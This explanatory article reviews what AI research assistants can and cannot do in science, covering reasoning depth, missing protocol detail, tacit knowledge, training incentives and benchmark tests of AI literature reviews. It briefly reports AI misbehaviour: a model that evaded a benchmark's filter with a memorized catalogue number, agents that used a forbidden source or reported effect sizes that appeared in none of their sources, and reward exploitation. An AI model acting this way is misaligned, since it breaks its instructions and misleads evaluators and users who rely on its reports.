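# What AI Research Assistants Can and Cannot Do in Science: Depth of Reasoning, Methodological Detail and Human Refinement

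## What AI research assistants do and what is said to limit them

An AI research assistant is software that uses a language model to do part of a scientific study. It may only find papers on a question, or it may work from the first idea to a finished manuscript. Tools now exist for almost every step. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists programs that compose research questions, help with literature reviews, find and clean data, and review papers, along with one that writes whole grant proposals.

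A language model is a program that predicts text. In pre-training, developers run a vast quantity of writing through it and adjust it until it predicts the next word well, and it picks up much of what the writing contains, including facts and habits of argument. In post-training, they make it more useful, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can confirm as correct. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing and gives better results on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. When "the AI" cannot do something, the cause may be the model or the lack of a tool that some other system has.

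### From chatbot to agent

The simplest AI research assistant is a chatbot. A researcher types a request, reads the reply and decides what to ask next. Without a search function, the chatbot draws only on its training text and whatever the researcher pastes in. A literature-search tool turns the question into queries, sends them to databases such as PubMed or Semantic Scholar, and uses a model to summarize the papers it finds. The reader can open those papers to check the summary. A hypothesis generator, such as Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, starts from a research goal, produces many candidate explanations and ranks them.

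Hypothesis generators are often agents, meaning models that use tools to work through many steps on their own. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which only answer queries. An agent can break a goal into steps, run several of them at once and correct errors as it goes. Software called the scaffold makes this possible by giving the model its instructions, memory, tools and working loop. Some agents also run experiments. The system in *Closing the Empirical Loop* ran studies on human participants and had to preregister its hypotheses, fixing its predictions in a record before it received any data. In a study of visual memory, only two of its five predictions were supported, both partially, which suggests that it did not simply report what it expected to find.

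The terminology is unsettled. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves "assistant" for tools under close human direction and distinguishes these from agentic systems, which carry out computational research in many steps; self-driving laboratories, which choose and perform physical experiments within a set domain; and AI Scientists, which combine all of these abilities and revise their hypotheses based on the results. King's robot Adam did this with yeast genes in the 2000s, using formal logic and no language model. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, treats assistants and agents as points on one scale of autonomy. This fits current products better, since ordinary chatbots now include research modes that work unattended for long stretches. In the broad sense, "AI research assistant" covers any language-model system used at any stage of research, from a chatbot to an agent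 with a laboratory.

### The stages of a study

A study runs roughly from a question through the literature, a hypothesis, a design, execution and analysis to a write-up, often returning to earlier stages. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 87 papers on AI systems by the stages each system handles, and gives a fair picture of how much AI helps at each stage.

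Research questions still come mostly from people. Tools can suggest them, but most systems in the survey began with a goal, a set of papers or a dataset that a researcher had picked. Assistants do the most with the literature, where they search, extract findings, summarise, and build databases or maps of linked concepts. They also produce many hypotheses, but Hasib and colleagues less often found a rigorous way of sorting them by novelty, plausibility, or whether a laboratory had the resources to test them.

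According to the survey, design is the weakest stage. An assistant should turn a hypothesis into a plan with materials, measurements and a procedure that somebody can follow, but few systems did this reliably. When the experiment is a computer program, an agent can write, run and fix it. People usually carry out laboratory experiments, as they did for the biomedical system Robin, though a few systems control robots. Assistants also write statistical code and draw plots for analysis, and they supply drafts, figures and references for the write-up. Google DeepMind attributes their strength in coding to the enormous amount of code available for training and the fact that a computer can usually check whether code works.

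In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that generated code can run without error while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that fluent manuscripts can make unsupported claims. Their survey, which covers work up to June 2026, finds assistants strongest on verifiable tasks, where results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as formal proofs or programs with tests. Performance drops sharply in open-ended research, where the question, the method and the standard of success still have to be worked out. A table of 26 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) shows the same pattern. Most of them automate running and analysing experiments, but few use the results to decide what to try next.

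### Three claims about their limits

People have criticized AI research assistants almost since the tools appeared. Alsup (2025), writing for the University of Florida, reported that researchers there had put ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini through six stages of a study with as little human help as possible, and had found them useful as assistants but no replacement for scientists. Those models are long out of date, but similar criticism continues, usually as three claims: the reasoning is shallow, the suggestions lack the detail needed to carry them out, and an expert has to finish the work. No result could refute these claims unless each one specifies a task, a comparison and a measure.

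Shallow reasoning can mean that, on problems with unpublished answers and several dependent steps, the assistant does clearly worse than a specialist or reaches its answer by steps that do not support it. The claim that assistants reason this way is false if models match specialists on new problems and their traces (step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, did and observed) show them dropping a hypothesis when the data go against it. Scores alone are not enough to test this, since a model can reach a right answer through bad steps.

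OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on expert-written, olympiad-style science questions with short answers, and 25% on research subtasks written by doctoral-level scientists. Another AI model graded each subtask response against a ten-point rubric, and a response needed seven points to pass. The gap is consistent with the idea that models reason less deeply on more open-ended problems. But the 25% does not mean that three quarters of the reasoning was wrong, because a response that earned six points still counted as a failure. OpenAI had also removed some tasks that its own models could already solve.

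Methodological detail is the quantities, conditions, controls, order of steps and decision rules needed to carry out a study. In a laboratory, much of it is written in a protocol, the step-by-step procedure. The rest is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled people seldom write down. To claim that an AI assistant's plan lacks methodological detail is to claim that a competent person in the field, holding only the plan, would have to make decisions that it should have specified, or would find that the decisions in it do not work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* gives examples from machine learning. Agents accepted a setting of 50,000 for the depth of a computation that had to finish in six hours. They went on testing a hypothesis after the baseline had come out 95% below established results. They also ran experiments with a single seed, meaning one draw of the random numbers,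 and so could not tell an effect from luck.

However, an assistant may leave out a detail for two different reasons. The model may be unable to give a workable value no matter how it is asked, or it may be able to but give a short answer to a short question. A study that grades the first reply to a one-line prompt measures only how the model answers by default, so its ability remains unknown. If the model can give the value, the user needs to ask only one more question, but a newcomer to the field may not know what to ask.

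In human refinement, a person selects, corrects, completes and checks AI output before relying on it. To test whether this is needed, judges can compare the same output before and after an expert has worked on it, without knowing which version is which. If the raw output does as well or better, the claim that refinement is needed fails for that task and that model. The fact that scientists refine AI output is weak evidence for the claim, because they may do it from caution or habit. Hasib and colleagues regard human judgement as a standing requirement for trustworthy discovery, whatever the systems become able to do. Their position concerns responsibility and keeping human skills alive, so one may hold it even if tests show that the assistants are better.

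### A worked example: a sugar, an enzyme and three tubes

In a made-up case, a biochemist asks an AI assistant how to test whether the sugar trehalose protects the enzyme lactase from heat. The assistant suggests heating the enzyme with and without trehalose, in triplicate, and comparing the remaining activity. The suggestion is sensible and contains no errors, but it leaves much for the biochemist to settle before doing the experiment.

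| Decision left open | Why the result depends on it |
|---|---|
| Concentrations | Sugars of this kind often protect proteins only at hundreds of millimoles per litre. At a tenth of that, a real effect may not show. |
| Buffer | Tris, a common choice, grows more acid as it warms, by about 0.8 of a pH unit over 30 °C. Phosphate barely moves. |
| Temperature and time | If the heat destroys all the activity, or none, the two groups look alike. A pilot run has to find conditions that leave about half. |
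| Controls | A thick sugar solution can slow the enzyme by itself, so the comparison needs unheated tubes with and without sugar, and tubes with no enzyme. |
| Readout | Activity could come from a colour reaction, as a percentage of the matching unheated tube, but some enzymes recover as they cool, so the timing has to be the same for all. |
| Replicates | Three readings of one tube show how steady the instrument is. Only separately prepared tubes show how much the experiment varies. |
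| Decision rule | Somebody must fix in advance how large a difference counts as protection, which test to use, and what to do with an odd value. |

Triplicate is a bench habit, and here it is too few. Suppose that the remaining activity varies between identically treated tubes with a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points, and that the biochemist wants to detect a difference δ of 15 points. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of announcing an effect that does not exist and asks for an 80% chance, called the power, of catching one that does. Under the normal approximation, the number of tubes per group is

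$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 10^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{15^2} \approx 6.97$$

which rounds up to 7. The value 1.96 belongs to the 5% level (two-sided) and 0.84 to the 80% power. With only three tubes per group the power is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}} - 1.96\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{15}{8.16} - 1.96\right) = \Phi(-0.12) \approx 0.45$$

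where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sugar that really does preserve 15 points of activity would fail this test more than half the time, and a careless reader would take the failure as evidence against it. The approximation is kind to small samples, too, because it treats the standard deviation as known. An ordinary t-test, which has to estimate the spread from the same few tubes, needs nine per group and gives triplicates a power of only about 30%.

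The biochemist can ask again, this time for a full protocol with concentrations, controls and a justified sample size. If the second reply handles the buffer and the unheated tubes properly and its sample size follows from its own figures, the first reply was merely short. If it heats the enzyme in Tris without comment, the problem is more than brevity. No assistant can learn the 10-point spread from reading, because it is specific to this enzyme in this laboratory, so the correct answer is to propose a pilot run. Google DeepMind concedes that base models lack practical know-how, such as how to get a cell line to grow. Laboratories can write some of it down in "skills", often plain text files that tell an agent how to do a task, and an assistant with such a file may do well where the bare model fails.

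### Kinds of evidence, and their dates

Graded tests put the same questions to every model, so scores are comparable, but they favour questions that can be marked. Expert ratings can cover open-ended work, though they record only what specialists think of a plan before anyone has tried it. Bench trials show whether a protocol works when somebody carries it out, but they are slow and few. Simulated laboratories are a cheaper substitute. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, an agent works for up to 24 hours with mock instruments in a virtual world. ARIA acknowledges that this tests how the agent searches for hidden rules, not whether it can make discoveries in a real laboratory.

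Traces of an assistant's work can show that it reached a good result by a flawed method, and whole projects show whether the stages of research fit together. Case reports of discoveries are the most striking evidence but the least representative, since few people write up failed attempts. Surveys and usage records describe what scientists do with assistants and how they feel about them, not how well the assistants work. The claim about human refinement depends most on experiments that compare the assistant alone with the assistant and an expert together.

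Findings about what AI can and cannot do in science go out of date quickly, and a claim such as "AI cannot do research-level mathematics" could be well supported in January and false by the autumn. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which experts score 70%, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath as recently as early 2026, and that its successor, Fable 5, scored 88%.

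Progress elsewhere has been slower, and the way it is measured can change. The best overall score on AstaBench, a collection of more than 2,400 research problems from the institute Ai2, was about 53% in August 2025. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reported a new best of 58.0% in April, from Claude Opus 4.7, with large gains in coding and complete projects but only moderate ones in data analysis and understanding the literature. Between the two rounds, Ai2 also had to replace the AI judge for complete projects with a newer, stricter one, and it re-scored the older results to keep the comparison fair. A reported result should therefore include the model, the date of the result and, if an AI did the scoring, the judge. The publication date is not a substitute for the date of the result. The survey by Hasib and colleagues appeared in September 2026 but covers papers only up to July 2025, so the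 weak link it found between hypothesis and test applies to systems at least fourteen months older than the article.

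## Why a model trained on published text may leave out working detail

A test score describes one model on one date, but arguments about how language models learn, if sound, imply that next year's models should have the same gaps. Four of these arguments bear on methodological detail. They concern the know-how that scientists leave out of their articles, the failures they never publish, training that rewards pleasing answers, and training that depends on a quick check.

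### What skilled people know but do not write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that people ride bicycles without being able to say how they keep their balance. Medical students who have learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook still have to practise at the bedside before they can recognise it. Instructions do not fully convey this kind of knowledge, because the pupil has to work out how to follow them and so discovers something the teacher could not say.

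In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had taken on people from it.

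One reason is that written information can omit working detail, as Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work. Circuit diagrams show connections but not distances, so people who worked from the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and made the wire too long. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor beside the electrode. Written information could also specify more precision than the laser needed. One laboratory struggled to machine electrodes to a precise mathematical curve, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

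Collins studied only one device, at a time when even its inventors did not fully understand it, and he accepted that someone might still build one from the literature. Some of the gaps were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, measured the gaps on a larger scale. They set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, and could not write a complete protocol for any of them without asking the original scientists. About half of the experiments needed few or some clarifications, and a fifth needed strong or extreme ones. The articles left out catalogue numbers, how densely the cells were growing when they received new DNA, and how many cells went into each mouse. For 32% of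 the experiments, the original scientists did not reply or were no help at all. Even after peer reviewers had approved the protocols, 67% needed changes once work began. The study examined articles rather than models, but a model cannot learn these details from articles that leave them out.

Only some of this missing knowledge could be written down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) separated five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on by personal contact. The right-hand column applies his account to written sources.

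| Kind of knowledge | Why it stays out of the article | Could writing carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The scientist guards a trick of the trade, or the journal has no room. | Yes, given space and goodwill. |
| Mismatched salience | The writer does not realise that the reader needs to know, and the reader does not know what to ask. | Yes, once somebody asks the right question. |
| Ostensive | People can grasp it only by seeing, feeling or having it pointed out. | No, though video might help. |
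| Unrecognised | The scientist does something important without knowing that it matters. | Only after somebody discovers that it matters. |
| Uncognised | People have the ability without knowing how they do it. | Philosophers disagree. |

Collins's example of uncognised knowledge is the ability to speak one's native language, which people acquire by imitation. Language models have since learned to produce good sentences from text alone, so a skill that nobody can put into words may still be learnable from enough examples of its use. Text provides such examples for language, but it contains only descriptions of people handling pipettes.

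If tacit knowledge explains the gaps in AI-written plans, the gaps should be worst for new techniques and steps done by hand, and should remain when the user asks for more detail. They should shrink once a technique has been packaged as a kit or built into a standard instrument. Bench trials can test these predictions, because following a protocol reveals missing steps.

### Dead ends that nobody publishes

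Journals prefer positive results, and even a successful article leaves out most of the failed attempts. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that a model trained on this record learns conclusions without the failures behind them. In the search for solid battery electrolytes, for example, several groups may have screened a family of materials and dropped it without publishing, so a model trained only on the literature has no reason to avoid it.

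Most of this is argument, but two studies provide relevant measurements. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed syntheses, and it was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. So records of failure contain useful information, although the study didn't compare the model with one that had seen only successes. In 2025 Ding and Li found that language models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis.

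Agents also make the opposite mistake of giving up too early. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran an automated research system on projects in more than ten fields and saw it abandon ideas after a single negative result when a bug was the more likely cause. A shortage of published failures could explain both errors, because models don't learn from articles when to persist or when to stop. But an explanation that fits opposite results is hard to refute. It becomes testable if it predicts that agents will judge when to stop less well than they do the rest of the work, and that training on records that include failures will improve that judgement. Researchers can check the first prediction in agents' traces, but the second needs a training experiment.

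### Answers that people like

Much post-training uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will choose, and developers train the assistant to score well with that second model. Raters may reward answers that are fluent and familiar. A rater who spends a minute on an answer cannot tell whether a protocol should specify 40 or 400 millimoles per litre, and an answer that omits the concentration avoids the risk of getting it wrong.

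Bisht and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, who found that models' answers became less diverse after this kind of training. In Bisht and colleagues' own experiment, 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. That is consistent with an effect of preference training, but models that had read the same literature might converge anyway. Similar answers also need not be vague, since 12 models could all give the same detailed protocol.

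The claim that a preference for familiar answers leads to general ones is therefore still untested. The opposite could be true, because raters may like answers full of exact figures. To test the claim, researchers would have to give the same requests to one model before and after preference training, which outsiders can do only where the developer has released both versions. Ratings and bench trials of finished products cannot separate the effect of preference training from the other causes.

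### Answers that a computer can check

Other training needs no human opinion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) amounts to making this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \operatorname{average}\big[\,r(y, y^*)\,\big] - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta, \pi_0)$$

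The average runs over the training questions and the model's attempts at them. Here y is an attempt, y* is the reference answer, and r is the program's mark, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model, π_θ, has drifted from a reference version, π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for this drift. Proofs, programs with tests, and games all fit this formula because a program can mark them, but a protocol for growing cells can't be marked until somebody uses it to grow cells.

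The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In his account, the tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone agrees on, and their solutions are easy to rank and can be checked quickly, many at a time and with little noise. His example of a poorly suited task is recommending a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

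Checking proofs by computer gives far more feedback than running laboratory experiments. A computer that checks one proof every five seconds gets through about 6.3 million in a year. Bisht and colleagues note that an attempt to synthesise a material can take months. Even at one attempt a month, a furnace yields only 12 results a year, and somebody still has to interpret them. Experimental results are also noisy. In the trehalose example, an experiment with three tubes per group would miss a real 15-point effect more than half the time, so a reward based on it would often go to the wrong answer.

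As evidence, Wei observes that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to check struggle to become popular, so few cases could have counted against the rule. Good checks are scarce even in computing. *Veritas* (2026) reports that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a check, and that training on a flawed check teaches the model to exploit the flaw. *K2-Horizon* (2026) examined tasks that every agent had failed. Among the false failures, the most common cause was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the checking program, which made the program reject every correct answer.

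*Autonomous Research Agents* ranks the available checks, with proof assistants at the top, tests and physical measurements below them, and a model's own opinion at the bottom. Of the nine systems in its sample that run the whole research loop by themselves, only one used a validated outside measurement within the loop, and that system predates language models.

If AI does best where answers are easy to check, it should be strong in mathematics and code and weak where a test takes weeks. The first half of this prediction has held up. In a 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said AI had progressed fastest in mathematics, though the two also discussed how it can take a century to show that a conceptual breakthrough is valuable.

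The second half depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. Some parts of a protocol, such as a dilution or a sample size, are calculations that a computer can mark, but knowing that a reagent from one supplier behaves oddly is not a calculation. Comparing the same models' results on coding tasks, bench trials and whole projects can show how far the skills transfer.

### Where the missing detail could come from

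An assistant with a search tool can look up a full protocol that it never learned, but Bisht and colleagues object that it cannot find details nobody recorded. An assistant must also recognise which details matter. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 13 astronomy papers. They could find stated facts and run well-defined calculations, but did not reliably notice when a fact in one part of a paper affected the analysis in another. For one paper, 12 workable versions of the analysis gave length scales from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

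Agents can sometimes work out what an article omits. Collins later argued that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is", according to Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, and divided it into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an agent to recover each of these when it writes code to reproduce a paper. It reads the code of cited papers, runs its own code and corrects it, and looks for habits shared by similar projects. On 40 papers its results came within about 10% of the official code's on average. Their definition of tacit knowledge is

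$$\mathcal{K} = \{\phi \in \Phi \;:\; \mathcal{R}_0 \nvdash \phi,\ \ \mathcal{R}_3 \vdash \phi\}$$

where Φ is the set of decisions needed to reproduce the paper, ℛ₀ is the paper alone, ℛ₃ adds all the other sources, and ⊢ means that the agent can settle the decision correctly. The definition therefore covers only knowledge that the agent is able to recover. It suits computing, where an agent can run the experiment again within minutes, and it excludes the hard cases at the bench.

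*Agentic Publication Protocol* (2026) proposes a new format for scientific publication that would preserve know-how along with results. Laboratory notebooks would supply failures as well as successes, if laboratories released them for training. In Collins's sapphire study, physicists in Glasgow spent three weeks trying to match a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings, using a piece that a Moscow colleague had left with them. The colleague then checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that this piece was worse than he had told them. But a notebook contains only what its writer noticed, and nobody would have written down the length of a wire that they thought unimportant.

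Experimental feedback could teach a model things that nobody has noticed, because a protocol with an unknown flaw still fails. The developers of *K2-Horizon* build training tasks from research papers because they think progress comes from proposing hypotheses, testing them and building on what works. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that systems must learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. Bisht and colleagues propose simulations as a faster check, though a model can learn from a simulation only the effects that its builders included. All of these are plans for training, and none yet provides evidence of better protocols at the bench.

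Finally, the first reply may just have been short, as in the trehalose example. If so, one general request for a complete protocol should supply most of what was missing. The request has to be general because a user who asks whether Tris is a suitable buffer for a heating experiment has already supplied the expert knowledge. Based on experience with their own system, Sun and colleagues doubt that prompting can replace know-how in a field, but they expect this limit to change as models improve. A bench trial can settle the question if the researchers ask for the full protocol and then follow it exactly.

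## Tests of literature reviews written by AI

Unlike bench work, reviewing the literature depends mostly on written material, so an AI assistant should be at its best here. How well it does depends on whether the review is a summary or a synthesis. A summary reports what each paper found. A synthesis requires finding all the relevant studies, judging how far to trust each one, working out why some disagree, and reaching a conclusion no more confident than the evidence allows. If eight small, careless trials find that a drug works and two large, careful ones find that it does not, a summary will list eight positive results and two negative ones, but a reviewer who synthesizes them may well conclude that the drug does not work.

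The strictest kind of literature review is the systematic review, in which the reviewers decide in advance where to search and which studies qualify. Those published by Cochrane, a medical research network, can take more than two years, and doctors and health agencies rely on them.

### The models of 2025

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, tried four AI tools on a subject they knew well, the use of eye measurements to detect disease elsewhere in the body. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations, did best. They gave its unedited reviews to experts and non-experts. The non-experts struggled to tell these reviews from human work. The experts found them readable and mostly sound, but lacking in critical appraisal and new insight. They also found references to articles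 that do not exist, descriptions of trials that never took place, and passages that paraphrased older reviews instead of the original studies. One expert added that most human reviews of this kind also lack critical appraisal and "are not as good as this". The article quotes the experts' comments but gives no scores, and the experts did not grade a human review for comparison.

Gathering data went worse. In an early trial described in *The shallowness of Deep Research*, the epidemiologist Kucharski asked the tool to collect every published measurement of antibodies against one coronavirus variant after vaccination. It missed a dataset from Kucharski's own group that contained hundreds of these measurements.

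Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, tested each step of a review separately. They had recently published a systematic review of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer, which narrowed 4,362 records to 18 studies. In February and April 2025 they had up to six models redo it from plain prompts.

- **Search:** Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding 13 of the 18 studies in about five minutes. The human search and selection had taken some 50 hours. Claude could not attempt the task because it had no access to the database, which was a limit of the system around the model.
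- **Data extraction:** Given the 18 papers, DeepSeek R1 filled in 93% of a 198-entry table correctly, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high only half. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 92% in February and 82% in April, although its version had not changed.
- **Judging quality:** A customised ChatGPT rated the risk of bias in each study and agreed poorly with the human ratings. Its kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.286.
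- **Writing:** No model wrote a satisfactory article, even when it had the papers and the finished human tables and figures.

Sollini and colleagues used simple prompts to imitate ordinary users, and they accept that better prompts might have raised the scores. Even so, the models were better at copying facts from papers than at judging them. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in 25 models, which were given the studies behind 100 medical reviews and so did not have to search for them. All the models lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings.

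Screening, in which reviewers discard irrelevant papers by reading titles and abstracts, seems easier. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews while cutting the reading by more than 60%. But screening can only sort what the search has found. In *MetaSyn* (2026), a test built on 422 meta-analyses (reviews that pool the numbers from many studies), a system that searched by keyword found 45% of the studies the human authors had included. It got the direction of the effect right 59% of the time.

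### SciConBench

Grok could not complete the extraction step in Sollini and colleagues' test because it found their published review on the web and returned the finished table. Any test that takes its answers from published reviews has this problem, since a model with web access may find them. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, SciConBench, to address this problem.

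SciConBench is a set of questions based on Cochrane reviews. A language model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the reviewers' conclusion serves as the answer. SciConBench adds new reviews every month, so it grew from 9,107 questions in January 2026 to 9,214 by October. The main results come from 268 of these questions, all from reviews that appeared after the tested models' training data ended.

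To score a reply, a program splits it and the expert conclusion into single facts. An AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, then labels each fact in the reply as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it, or neither, and checks which of the experts' facts the reply covers. If the reply contains n facts, of which s have support and c contradict the review, and if it covers m of the experts' k facts, then

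$$P = \frac{s}{n}\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right), \qquad R = \frac{m}{k}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, P, measures correctness, and recall, R, measures completeness. F1 is high only when both are high. Suppose a reply makes 30 statements, of which the review supports 14 and contradicts 2. The reply also covers 4 of the experts' 10 facts. Its precision is 0.44, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is about 0.42.

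Two doctors who labelled a sample agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels, and the AI judge agreed with them about as often. So the judge is roughly as good as a doctor, but doctors often disagree about precision.

Jung and colleagues ran the models in what they call a clean room to stop them from looking up the answer. A filter checked every search result and web page and removed Cochrane's own sites, anything with "Cochrane" or the review's title in its heading, and papers that appeared after the review. It also blocked web pages with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their text. DeepSeek V4 Pro still got around the filter by using a memorized catalogue number to fetch a review from another database, until the researchers blocked this method.

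| System | F1, open web | Clean-room precision | Clean-room recall | Clean-room F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 0.508 | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.298 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Deep Research (100 questions) | 0.351 | 0.357 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.392 | 0.384 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
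| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | 0.175 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.145 |

The figures are averages over questions, so the last column does not follow from the two before it.

Every system did worse in the clean room, mainly because on the open web the agents had been finding the Cochrane review itself, which their instructions told them not to use. For most systems, the filter removed material from between half and four fifths of their Google searches. Many good medical papers mention Cochrane, so the filter could also have removed legitimate evidence, but in a sample that Jung and colleagues checked by hand, about 93% of the blocked material gave away the answer. Without the leaked answers, searching added almost nothing to the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory alone, 0.382 with the open web and 0.297 in the clean room. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly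 worse with clean-room search than with no tools at all.

Newer models have improved, though not uniformly. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues ran seven of them in the clean room on 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411, while the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312. The questions differed from the earlier 268, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress. The test also left out some of the strongest systems, since Anthropic's entry was an Opus model rather than a Fable model, and Google's was a Flash model.

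The agents' errors are better evidence of their depth of reasoning than their scores. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures in finding or choosing sources in 6. Agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review that contradicted them. They also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents cardiovascular disease, although Cochrane reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low. The sample is small and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but Polzak and colleagues found the same fault.

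Products that people already use for health questions also made errors, even when they could find the Cochrane reviews on the open web. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. About half of OpenEvidence's conclusions contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one point.

### A published review as the standard

A conclusion can score low on SciConBench even if most of it is true, because the precision formula treats a true statement that the Cochrane review does not mention the same as an invented one that the review does not contradict. In the clean room, the review supported 45% of o3 Deep Research's facts, contradicted 6% and did not address the other 49%. Contradictions are more serious, and 73% of o3's conclusions contained at least one, but a conclusion with 30 facts has many chances to include one.

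Some contradictions are also open to dispute. As an example of a reversed finding, Jung and colleagues quote o3's statement that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain did not significantly improve survival or recovery. According to the Cochrane review, surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Both statements could be true, because o3's is about one kind of operation and the review's is about clot surgery in general.

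Jung and colleagues' test also has no human score for comparison. When they submitted the Cochrane reviews' own conclusions as answers, these scored 0.95, which confirms that a near-perfect answer can score highly. We don't know how a second team of experts would score if they redid the review from scratch, but it might well be far below 0.95. Other tests depend even more heavily on one group's choices. Sollini and colleagues used their own review as the standard, and *SciLitBench* (2026) judges every paper against the protocol of a single review.

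In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Vovk et al., 2026), a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher searched the literature for each of eight projects in their own fields. Separately, students who did not know the projects put the same questions to ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2025. The experts chose 194 papers, and each AI system found between 11 and 18 of them. This count is harsh, because competent people can choose very different papers, and because a paper that the expert filed as "recent" and the model as "highly cited" did not count as a match. The experts also judged 119 of Deep Research's 157 suggestions to be relevant papers that they had missed, and rejected only 20. Gemini suggested more papers, but the experts rejected nearly half of them.

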